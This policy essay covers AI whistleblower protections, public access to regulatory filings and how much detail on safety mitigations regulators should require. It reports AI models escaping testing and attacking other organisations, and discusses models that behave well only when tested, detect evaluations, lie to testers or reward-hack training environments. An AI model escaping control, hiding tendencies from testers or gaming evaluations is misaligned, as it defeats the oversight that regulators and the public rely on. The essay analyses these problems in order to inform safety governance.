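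### Warnings inside OpenAI

The clearest recent example comes from The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), which reports that two employees e-mailed top executives with concerns that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. This was months before OpenAI's models escaped from testing and attacked other organisations. Executives told the employees that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time.

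OpenAI's public framework describes its sandboxes but does not disclose that staff thought the monitoring was inadequate. Employees wrote the e-mails before the escape, so OpenAI cannot dismiss them as hindsight, but they do not prove that better monitoring would have prevented it. The company says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit in October 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes his essay in The Atlantic, which says OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he objected that the company releases systems first and strengthens their safeguards when problems emerge. OpenAI openly calls this approach "iterative deployment", so this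 part of his criticism was an insider's judgement of a known policy, whereas the e-mails revealed something outsiders could not have known.

### The exit agreements of 2024

Employees who leave can usually speak more freely than those who stay, but at OpenAI this once carried a financial risk. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage of the agreements.

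That September, William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate hearing that departing staff lost all their shares unless they agreed not to criticise OpenAI and to keep the agreement itself secret. San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, quoted his testimony. The secrecy explains why outsiders took so long to learn of the terms.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. California's legislators tried to address both problems in 2025.

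### What SB 53 protects

The second half of *California Senate Bill 53* adds whistleblower rules to the state's Labor Code. A frontier developer must not retaliate against a "covered employee" for making certain reports, or use a contract or policy to prevent such reports. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

It is unclear how many people SB 53's whistleblower protections cover. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, finds that a broad reading would include anyone with some responsibility for information security, because the theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading would include only the safety staff who work on catastrophic risks. An engineer who writes examples of refusals for the virology chatbot might be covered only under the broad reading, though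 she would know more than almost anyone about how the company built that mitigation.

Covered employees can report two things, if they have reasonable cause to believe them:

- that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk
- that the company has broken SB 53's rules on transparency

The second is more useful for learning about mitigations, because those rules prohibit materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. If the virology company says that its filter screens every reply, but managers have turned it off for some customers, the engineer can report the false statement. She can do this even if she isn't a covered employee, because California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, already protects any employee who reports a violation of the law. LawAI points out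 that employees can now correct a company's public claims about its safety framework for the first time, though only by telling the authorities.

The whistleblower rules also apply to more models than the rest of SB 53. A company must publish a transparency report only for a frontier model, but its covered employees can report a catastrophic danger from any of its foundation models. Anthropic's safety staff could therefore warn the state even about Claude models trained with too little computing power to count as frontier models.

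A covered employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. Journalists, outside researchers and the public are not on the list. LawAI adds that employees can report danger to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' own incident reports, only if they also allege a violation of the law.

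Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel. They must send an employee who files a report monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with their officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. A board could learn from these reports that a safeguard described in the system card was missing. Anonymity may be hard to preserve. If only five people worked on a filter, managers could probably guess who complained about it, and LawAI notes that the law does not explicitly forbid them from trying to identify the person.

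### What happens after retaliation

An employee who sues for retaliation must first show that her report probably contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even if she had said nothing. This helps employees a great deal, because companies seldom write down that they fired someone for complaining.

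A judge can temporarily block a dismissal while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other covered employees into silence. An employee who wins can also recover reasonable legal fees.

Commentators disagree about the other remedies. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the law for ambiguous remedies and a lack of compensatory and punitive damages. LawAI thinks that an employee could recover damages in a retaliation suit. They could both be partly right, because SB 53 does not list damages but lets employees use remedies under other state laws. LawAI puts the state's own fine for retaliation at no more than $10,000 per violation, which is negligible for a company with over $500 million in revenue.

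Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual report on what covered employees have told the state. It can contain only anonymous, combined information, and must leave out anything that would expose trade secrets or identify an employee. The public might learn, for example, that eight people had reported misleading safety claims, but not which companies had made them or which mitigations were involved. The employees' own reports are exempt from public records requests, but the attorney general can pass them to legislators, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government.

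### The dispute over the September amendments

San Francisco Public Press compared drafts of SB 53 and found that lawmakers rewrote dozens of lines between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the final vote. Earlier drafts protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The final version protects only employees in certain safety roles, and only when they report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law.

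Two organisations that had supported the early draft were disappointed. Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers in the technology industry, called the narrower scope "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a watchdog group, said that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a problem would cause enough damage to qualify.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that it was the first law he knew of to protect employees who report a dangerous practice that may be legal. The newspaper countered that laws on aviation, cars and railways have done this for years and protect contractors too. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the amendments more directly. He said that if too many people qualified, more might misuse the protection, and that the drafters also took companies' worries about trade secrets seriously.

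Covered employees can report a foreseeable risk before any harm occurs, and they need reasonable cause to believe the risk exists, not proof. San Francisco Public Press goes too far in reporting that the law generally protects employees only after harm has occurred, except when they predict a catastrophe. It bases this on the list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve death or injury, but that list helps determine which employees are covered, not what they can report.

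Rosenberg's complaint about the size of the harm is harder to answer. An engineer may know that a filter fails but not whether the harm could reach the law's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The two OpenAI employees would have faced this problem. The law allowed them to complain to executives, as they did, but they would have had to connect poor monitoring to a disaster of that size or to a violation of the law. Even the later Hugging Face intrusion did not cause harm on that scale.

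Gandhi's argument about trade secrets is a good reason to limit who can receive a report. It is a weaker reason to exclude contractors, because a contractor's report to the attorney general is as confidential as an employee's. According to LawAI, AI companies often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). So a contractor who discovers that a company has ignored the results has less protection than an employee would.

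It is still unclear who asked for the changes. Wiener told San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his spokesperson declined to name the people involved. New York relies instead on an existing state law, which protects employees who reasonably believe there is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". LawAI notes that this can include serious harm to one person.

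### Protection in the European Union

In 2019, the EU adopted a general whistleblower law, Directive 2019/1937. Article 87 of the AI Act extends it to people who report breaches of the Act. Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026, the day the Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models.

The directive protects more people than SB 53 does, including contractors, former employees and shareholders who learn of a breach through their work. LawAI adds that the directive also covers family members, which would matter in an industry where couples often work for the same few companies. People can report to their employer or go straight to the authorities. Unlike SB 53, the directive also lets them go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public.

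The AI Office has run an online reporting tool since November 2025. People can write anonymously in any official EU language, and officials can ask them questions without learning who they are. The chairs and vice-chairs had asked for such a dedicated channel in their statement on the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code of practice. They also wanted it to give people the same rights as the member states' channels, including deadlines for a response and clear rules on revealing trade secrets. Article 87 was not yet in force during the tool's first eight months, so someone who reported only a breach of the AI Act could not rely on that article for protection.

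Companies that sign the code also promise, in Measure 8.3, to promote a healthy attitude to risk among their staff. The measure's examples include reminding workers of the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against those who tell the authorities about systemic risks. The non-retaliation example covers reports of risks as well as breaches of the law, but the code lists it as a sign of a healthy culture, not as a separate duty.

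Many of the leading developers' safety researchers work in California, which limits these protections. One of them could send the AI Office evidence that a Model Report described a filter that did not exist. If her employer then fired her, she would probably need an American court to get her job back, and SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among the authorities she can report to.

### The federal bill

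Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would be the first federal law specifically to protect people who work in AI, and would let them warn Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026) explains that employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and twice their lost pay.

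The bill would also set a lower threshold for protection than California's. Sayidali and colleagues call it the strongest proposal so far because it protects reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Courts already know this standard from the whistleblower law for federal employees. Someone who had foreseen the Hugging Face intrusion would have had a much better chance of protection under it.

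As of June 2026, the bill had not advanced beyond the Senate's health and labour committee, where it was referred on the day Grassley introduced it. In June, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules, which also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The draft Great American AI Act also contains whistleblower protections. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in January will have to be reintroduced.

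| | SB 53: reports of danger | California: reports of lawbreaking | EU directive and Article 87 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees in certain safety roles | Any employee | Employees, contractors, former staff and others | Employees; the defence amendment adds contractors |
| What they can report | Danger from a catastrophic risk | Any violation of the law, including SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | A substantial and specific danger, among other things |
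| Whom they can tell | Attorney general, federal authorities, some people in the company | Government agencies, some people in the company | Employer, authorities and sometimes the public | Congress, Justice Department, managers |
| In force? | Since January 2026 | Yes, since before SB 53 | Since August 2026 | No |

### Telling a regulator and telling a researcher

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three safety researchers. Sources told the Wall Street Journal that the researchers had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

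The three disputed this, saying that OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety (Huo 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). They also published an open letter warning of a "chilling" effect on other employees (Dent 2026, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

Under SB 53, if the researchers had raised a catastrophic risk with their managers and could show that this contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired them anyway. A company could well cite mishandling of confidential information as an independent reason. But SB 53 would not protect the researchers for sharing information with an outside safety organisation, which is reportedly why OpenAI fired them, because such an organisation is not a permitted recipient, however serious the information. Nolan (2026),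 in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes from the case that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The leaked e-mails are an exception, but people who leak such material take a considerable risk.

Trade-secret law makes a similar distinction. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives employees immunity if they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. An engineer could therefore give the attorney general the virology chatbot's refusal data to prove that the company had lied about it. If she gave the same data to a university laboratory looking for weaknesses in the chatbot, the company could sue her.

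An official who receives such a file may be able to do little with it. LawAI warns that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene over a danger that breaks no law, and that both the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services need outside expertise to judge these reports. An independent researcher might spot the weakness quickly, but the state has no duty to share the file with one.

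Whistleblowers also report what has gone wrong. Someone who knows that a company skipped a round of refusal training has a reason to contact the authorities, but a colleague who found a way to make refusals work reliably in 40 languages does not, even though other developers could use her method to make their own models safer.

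## The rules that keep filings confidential

The EU, California, the US federal government and Britain all have laws that let researchers and other outsiders request official records, including documents that a developer submitted to a regulator. All of these laws have exceptions that cover most of what a safety researcher would want.

Suppose the company behind the virology chatbot has sent the AI Office a Model Report covering its refusal training and output filter, and a researcher at a university in Vienna wants to read it.

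### What Article 78 requires of officials

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect confidential business information, trade secrets and source code. They must also protect public security and the Act's inspections and investigations. The European Commission's code of practice confirms that this duty covers everything signatories send to the AI Office under the safety chapter, which includes the Model Report.

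Article 78 makes an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, such as journalism and the exposure of wrongdoing in the public interest. This exception may help a reporter who already has a leaked filing, but it doesn't give researchers a right to receive filings.

Officials may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for their work, and must delete it once they no longer need it. A researcher who asks a few years after a model's release may therefore find that the AI Office no longer has the file. The developer might still have a copy, but the researcher has no right to request it.

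The Commission can also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement, so a foreign official could read a Model Report that the researcher in Vienna cannot.

### Asking the Commission for a document

The researcher's right to ask comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001). It applies to documents the Commission has received as well as those it wrote. EU citizens and residents have this right, while the Commission can choose whether to answer anyone else. A request goes through up to five steps:

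1. The researcher identifies the document in writing. She does not have to explain why she wants it.
2. The Commission consults the company, unless it is already clear whether it should release the document.
3. Within 15 working days, or 30 in exceptional cases, the Commission releases all or part of the document or refuses with reasons.
4. If it refuses, she has 15 working days to ask it to reconsider. The Commission has the same time limits again, and missing them counts as a refusal.
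5. She can then complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration, or sue in the EU's General Court.

She can obtain only documents that the Commission holds. These should include signatories' Model Reports, but not the Annex XI documentation or the detailed descriptions of mitigations unless the AI Office has requested them.

Four exceptions could block the request. The Commission must refuse if releasing the document would undermine:

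- a company's commercial interests, including its intellectual property
- the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits
- public security
- a decision the Commission has not yet made, if the harm to its decision-making would be serious

An "overriding public interest in disclosure" can outweigh three of these exceptions, but not the one for public security. The Commission could therefore withhold a list of what the biology filter detects, however useful the list would be to researchers. It must still release any parts of a document that no exception covers. In principle, the researcher might receive a Model Report that names the refusal training and the filter, with the details blacked out.

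The public-interest test has rarely helped applicants much, and *The Anaemic Existence of the Overriding Public Interest in Disclosure* (Wyatt, 2019) criticises how the EU's courts have interpreted it. In a reply to the Ombudsman about another company's report, the European Commission cited rulings that an applicant must show precisely how releasing a document would serve the public interest, and that general appeals to transparency are not enough. The researcher would have to meet this standard without having read the document.

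### The closest test so far

No request for a Model Report or an Annex XI file appears to have become public by early December 2026. The closest case concerns the social network X, which must assess the risks of its service under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms.

On 26 September 2023, a journalist asked the Commission for the risk report X had sent it 12 days earlier. The Commission refused in November, citing X's commercial interests, and the next day the journalist asked it to reconsider. In December, the Commission opened a formal investigation of X. It did not answer the journalist until June 2024, when it refused again and cited the investigation as a further reason.

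The European Commission did not assess X's report passage by passage before refusing public access to it. It relied on a general presumption, which EU courts have allowed in some competition cases, that releasing anything in an investigation file would harm the investigation and the company. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) found that this was maladministration. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, reasoned that the DSA requires platforms to publish these reports eventually, so X could not expect all of its report to stay secret.

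The Commission also argued that an interest in checking whether a platform obeys the law is private. Anjinho disagreed, pointing out that such platforms can enable serious violations of people's rights. One requester made a similar argument in the correspondence published as *X's DSA risk assessment*, comparing the document to a health inspector's report on a restaurant.

The Ombudsman sided with the journalist, but she can only make recommendations. The Commission rejected hers, and the journalist did not get the full report. She closed the case in May 2026, more than two and a half years after the request. X had published a redacted version in November 2024, and the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had not contested any of the redactions.

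A request for a Model Report would probably have less chance of success. The Ombudsman's main argument would not apply, because the AI Act does not require companies to publish Model Reports. The Commission also cited the DSA's special rules on who can see an investigation file to support its presumption. The AI Act has had similar rules since 10 August 2026, when the Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* took effect. The text on EUR-Lex links these rules to a person's right to see their own file, a right that helps a developer under investigation but not a researcher.

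The X case would still help the researcher in one respect. Anjinho found that the Commission cannot refuse to assess a document just because the company might not answer a consultation, and that it must reach its own view even if the company does answer. If the virology company marked its whole Model Report as secret, the Commission would still have to show that an exception applied. But if the AI Office had opened an investigation, it could try to use the general presumption again. It might even try this earlier, when it has only sent information requests like those to OpenAI and Anthropic that Euronews reported in October.

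### Requests for the Commission's own papers

Outsiders have had more success with documents about AI policy. In April 2023, a non-governmental organisation asked the European Commission's trade department for its papers on the proposed AI Act. The European Ombudsman (2024) reports that the Commission missed its deadlines and then identified 14 documents. It released three in full and seven with only personal data removed. It withheld two entirely and parts of two more because it feared harm to international relations. The Commission settled the resulting complaint in November 2024.

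These papers could show how officials negotiated the law, but not how any company trains a model. Requests for them can also be slow. A researcher who asked in December 2025 for papers on the drafting of the code of practice waited about two months for a substantive reply, which was a proposal to narrow the request to 15 documents. Complaints about access to documents made up more than 40% of the Ombudsman's cases in 2024, up from about 30% in earlier years, and Anjinho blamed the rise largely on delays (The Brussels Times' *EU transparency complaints spike as Ombudsman warns of document delays*).

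### California's exemptions and redactions

In California the researcher would probably get a quick refusal, because SB 53 exempts incident reports, summaries of internal-use risks and employees' reports from the Public Records Act. AGORA's copy of the exemption contains no public-interest test. Even within OES, only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries of internal-use risks.

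The list of exempt records does not include other correspondence. A researcher could request the letter in which a developer tells OES how often it will send its summaries, but another exemption in the Public Records Act might cover it, and the letter would reveal nothing about the company's mitigations.

Under SB 53, a developer may redact its published safety framework or transparency report where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

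A good redaction notice can be informative. The virology company might black out a sentence and explain, "We removed the languages in our refusal training data, because attackers could target the missing ones." The public would learn that the data covers only some languages and that the company considers the others possible weak points. An investigator could later compare the notice with the original text.

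But a company has to explain a redaction only if it wrote the information down. SB 53 requires no construction detail, so the virology company can leave the languages out of its report without having to explain why. The rule therefore makes it easier for a company to omit details than to include and redact them.

### US testing records and Exemption 4

The federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) applies to CAISI. Suppose the virology company gave CAISI a design document for its filter, and CAISI then tested the filter. A researcher who requests the design document and the record of the test is likely to face different obstacles for each.

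Exemption 4 of the Act would probably block the request for the design document. It covers trade secrets, as well as "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that the government obtained from an outside source. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made this exemption much easier to use.

The Argus Leader, a newspaper in South Dakota, had asked the Agriculture Department how much money each shop took in food stamps. Under a test that courts had used since 1974, officials who wanted to withhold such information usually had to show that releasing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test by six votes to three. It ruled that information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has assured the owner of privacy. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing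 for the three justices who disagreed, would still have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

AI developers easily meet the majority's standard because they keep their filter designs secret and share them with CAISI under agreements that promise confidentiality. Before 2019, the researcher could have argued that a description of a retired filter would not help the company's competitors much. She can still try a version of this argument, because a 2016 amendment to FOIA requires officials to foresee some harm before they withhold a record. A federal appeals court applied that rule to Exemption 4 in a 2022 case about drug files, but it accepted harm to the drug company's commercial interests as enough.

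CAISI's test results are harder to withhold under Exemption 4, because the government produced them rather than obtaining them from the company. Officials could still remove passages that reveal the filter's design. They might also use other exemptions, such as those for internal deliberations or classified information. The hacking tests under Executive Order 14409 are classified, so a request for them would also face the exemption for classified information.

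Federal law lets a government laboratory withhold commercially sensitive results for up to five years if they come from a cooperative research and development agreement, a type of contract with a company. This applies even to results that the laboratory's own staff produced. It is unclear whether this protection covers CAISI's tests, because NIST called its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic memoranda of understanding, which do not automatically carry it.

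Protect Democracy's FOIA lawsuit over the secret testing framework concerned the government's own rules. No one appears to have used FOIA to obtain a developer's description of its mitigations.

### Requests to the UK's testers

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which has to answer requests under Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000. Section 41 exempts information that an outside party gave the government if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that party could sue over. This exemption would probably cover the internal policies and prototypes that OpenAI gave the institute.

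UK AISI's own test results did not come from the company, so section 43 is more relevant. It covers trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests. Officials must weigh that harm against the public interest in release. A researcher could argue that millions of people rely on the filter and deserve to know that testers broke it. The department could reply that companies voluntarily let UK AISI test their models and might stop if it released the results. It could also refuse on national security grounds.

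In Britain, the Information Commissioner can order a department to release a document it has refused to disclose, while in the EU, the European Ombudsman can only recommend release.

| | EU | California | US federal | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a right to ask | EU citizens and residents | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone |
| Normal time for a first answer | 15 working days | 10 days | 20 working days | 20 working days |
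| Can the public interest outweigh commercial secrecy? | Yes, but applicants seldom prove it | Not for the filings SB 53 exempts | Not under Exemption 4 | Yes, under section 43 |
| Who can overturn a refusal | General Court | State courts | Federal courts | Information Commissioner, then a tribunal |

### The argument over secrecy

Supporters of confidentiality argue that companies tell officials more when the information stays private. The European Commission's *Recital 167* page gives the Act's reason for Article 78 as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities. In the X case, the Commission warned that releasing reports could damage its dialogue with platforms. Anjinho replied that this was unlikely, because the law requires platforms to cooperate and the Commission can fine those that refuse.

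Fines can make a company answer a question, but they are less effective at making it answer frankly. Under the code, the virology company should state when its safety case would no longer hold. If rivals and journalists could read the answer, its lawyers might replace "our filter fails on coded messages" with "performance may vary". The argument that confidentiality encourages candour is therefore fairly strong for Model Reports and informal talks, but weaker for basic facts that a company has to provide anyway, such as which kinds of mitigation it used.

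The risks of exposing trade secrets and enabling misuse are better reasons to withhold particular details than to withhold whole documents. Neither a rival nor an attacker would gain much from learning that a filter exists or that an outside evaluator tested it. But a regulator may prefer to withhold the whole document, because deciding which sentences are dangerous takes time and expertise, and a mistake could be irreversible.

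Gauci (2025) argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that Article 78 goes further and lets companies use trade secrecy to obstruct the regulators themselves. This seems overstated for general-purpose AI models. The "strictly necessary" rule limits what officials may request, but the Commission can demand documents under Article 91 and fine a company that gives misleading answers.

Gauci's stronger argument cites a February 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company. The company had refused to explain an automated decision, saying its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a regulator or court, not the company, must assess such a claim. The case concerned a person's right to an explanation of a decision about them, so the ruling does not give researchers access to Model Reports.

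Critics also object that secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the regulator. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law, which relies on companies to manage risks and on government bodies to verify their claims. But if the AI Office accepted one vague sentence about refusal training, or OES left a summary unread, the public could not tell from the filings.

Confidentiality still allows some outside checks. The Ombudsman's staff inspected X's confidential report, courts can review the Commission's decisions, and the AI Office's Scientific Panel can prompt requests for information. But the Ombudsman's job was to judge whether the Commission had handled a request properly, not whether X's mitigations worked. The panel's scientists are better qualified to judge that, but they cannot publish what they see.

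The reasons for secrecy also weaken with time. An attacker could use a description of the virology company's current filter, but probably not a description of one it retired five years ago. Under the EU regulation, exceptions apply only while the content still justifies them, though protection for commercial interests can last more than 30 years. SB 53 sets no date for making its exempt filings public.

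## Should the rules ask how a mitigation was built?

A regulator with full access to a filing can still learn only what the developer had to write down. Some people who want developers to report on their safeguards think the reports should include the data, training steps and reasons behind a mitigation. Others would settle for evidence that the mitigation works.

### Methods, results and management

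Researchers who study regulation distinguish between rules about methods, results and management. For the chatbot that can answer advanced virology questions, a law could require the company to:

- use a particular method, such as training the chatbot on at least 10,000 examples of refusals
- achieve a particular result, such as giving dangerous help in fewer than one in 1,000 test conversations
- manage the risk itself, by looking for dangers, choosing its own safeguards, testing them and keeping records

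*Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) favours rules about management. It argues that AI models differ too much and change too quickly for a regulator to specify good designs, and that general-purpose models have too many uses for one uniform test. Food factories pose a similar problem, so food safety laws make each one identify its own hazards. The paper cites studies in which foodborne illness fell after such rules took effect, and toxic air pollution fell in US states that made companies plan how to prevent it. Coglianese and Crum would still prescribe a response to a few well-understood dangers, for instance by making chatbots refer users who ask about self-harm to a crisis hotline.

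The EU code and California's SB 53 mostly regulate management too. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left out numerical performance targets and "instead sharpened the reporting Commitments".

Requiring companies to describe a method is different from requiring them to use it. Coglianese and Crum oppose mandating fixed designs, yet they suggest that companies could be required to show regulators "all the relevant data and training information" from their risk management. Their objections to prescribed methods therefore don't directly apply to requiring companies to disclose how they built a mitigation. The objections would apply if officials started treating one company's description as a template for everyone else.

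### Why tests may not be enough

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, give a logical reason to look beyond test results. A model that hides a dangerous tendency whenever someone tests it has the same test record as a model without the tendency. They call a safety claim "fragile", even if it is true, when an independent party cannot repeat the check under comparable conditions or when the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim.

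They accept that tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as whether a model has a particular ability. A test can show that the virology chatbot refused 99% of a set of requests, but not that it would behave the same way if it concluded that nobody was watching.

Adding more tests may not help. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) points out that tests often differ from real use in small ways, such as the format of a prompt or the tools available. A model that detects these differences can behave well in every test and badly elsewhere. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measures whether models can tell tests from real use by comparing tests with records of the institute's staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

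Seth and Sankarapu probably overstate what the laws demand. They checked only four of the 21 laws and policies in their survey against the original texts. They list SB 53 among the laws whose safety claims outsiders cannot verify with their current access, but SB 53 requires a company only to describe how it manages the risk of a model evading oversight, not to prove that the model has no hidden aims. Their argument is stronger against companies that volunteer such a claim, as Anthropic did in its August risk report.

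Some training choices also make later tests less informative, and the EU code notes that training on examples of bad behaviour is one of them. Suppose a company finds that its chatbot lies to testers, and trains it on transcripts of those lies marked as wrong. The chatbot may become more honest, or it may learn to avoid only the kinds of lie that testers know how to catch. It would score well in either case. Officials would need to know what was in the training data to tell that the score deserved less trust.

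Other safety work leaves nothing in the finished product for a tester to examine. Companies train models in simulated environments, such as a programming task with automatic scoring, and a model can learn to cheat if the scoring has loopholes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes an Anthropic employee who called strengthening these environments the "[m]ain way we've defended against reward hacks". Anthropic also reviews environments for signs that they might encourage a model to seek power. It has acknowledged that these reviews missed some problematic environments before training and that it has not measured how well the reviews work. A tester could discover that the model cheats, but would struggle to trace the cheating to a particular environment.

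The opening principles of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also give officials a reason to ask about methods. Signatories recognise that they will often need to use at least the state of the art, and officials can hardly judge whether a method meets that standard without knowing what the method is. The code also encourages the wider adoption of new methods that are more efficient and achieve "equal or superior safety or security outcomes", but other companies cannot adopt a method they have never seen described.

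### The case for asking only about results

A list of approved methods can go out of date within months. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body whose members include leading developers, calls mitigations for the most capable models "nascent" and sets out their known limitations. If a law had listed approved methods that year, companies might still be using them to satisfy officials after finding better ones. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* warns more generally that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies.

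Officials may also reward companies for using a method rather than for getting results, because it is easier to check that a company trained its chatbot on 50,000 refusals than that the training worked. Coglianese and Crum give an example from discrimination law. A regulator could ban developers from using data on race, but a compliant developer's model might still discriminate by using postcodes that correlate with race. The ban could even make the discrimination harder to find, since developers need data on race to measure it.

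Supporters of results-only rules can also point out that publishing the details of a mitigation helps attackers and rivals. A company that spent two years developing a better method might regret the investment if it had to publish that method. If the public mainly wants a chatbot that does not help anyone make a weapon, a reliable measurement of how often it gives such help seems more useful than a description of how it was trained.

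The weakness of this position is that it depends on having a reliable measurement.

### One safeguard described three ways

Suppose the virology company has combined refusal training with an output filter. It could describe them to outsiders in three ways.

An example of an outcome statement is "We tested the chatbot with 2,000 attacks written by outside specialists. It gave usable help with growing a dangerous virus in four cases."

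**Named method:** "We trained the chatbot to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, and added a filter that screens its replies."

A construction account might read: "Virologists wrote 12,000 dangerous requests in English, Spanish and Mandarin, and 12,000 harmless ones that looked similar. We rewarded the chatbot for refusing the dangerous requests and answering the harmless ones. We also trained it on 1,500 of the 2,000 attacks we later used to test it. A filter gives each finished reply a danger score from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.8. When we set the limit at 0.6, it blocked one in 20 replies to vaccine researchers."

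| | What a regulator learns | What a researcher learns | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome statement | The chatbot failed in 0.2% of tests | The safeguards work fairly well together, but not why | Attacks rarely work, so another chatbot may be easier |
| Named method | The company has two safeguards, of unknown strength | Which methods are in use and therefore worth studying | A disguised request may not be enough, because a filter also checks the reply |
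| Construction account | The test was easier than it looked, and covered up to three languages in training | Enough to try the approach on a small public model | Which languages to avoid, and how the filter makes its decision |

The construction account changes the meaning of the outcome statement. The company had trained the chatbot on three quarters of the attacks in the test, so only 500 were new to it. If all four failures were among those 500, the failure rate against new attacks was 0.8%, four times the published figure. The outcome statement was accurate, but a regulator who read only that statement would have been too confident in the chatbot.

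The account would be just as misleading without the test results, so an official needs both to judge the chatbot. The account describes a careful process, with experts and thousands of examples, and an official might assume that so much work had produced a strong safeguard.

Researchers and attackers would value different parts of the account. Researchers would probably gain most from the idea of pairing dangerous requests with harmless ones that look similar, which might teach a model to refuse without turning away vaccine scientists. That idea would not help an attacker much. An attacker would want the filter's limit and the list of languages, but researchers could learn a good deal without the exact limit.

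### Which details are dangerous to share

Charnock and colleagues' proposal on models that companies use internally similarly distinguishes alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. They think information on alignment practices will generally not reveal specific vulnerabilities, but details of a monitor or classifier could. This supports asking for more public detail on training than on filters, though developers have usually been more open about their filters.

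The distinction is useful but too simple. The languages in the refusal data are part of the virology company's alignment training, but an attacker who knows them can infer where the chatbot may be weak. Separating the general method from its gaps would be safer. The company could publish how it rewarded refusals and give the list of languages to the regulator in confidence.

Charnock and colleagues weigh four categories of information in this way:

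| Category | Main benefit of disclosure | Main risk | How they would reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
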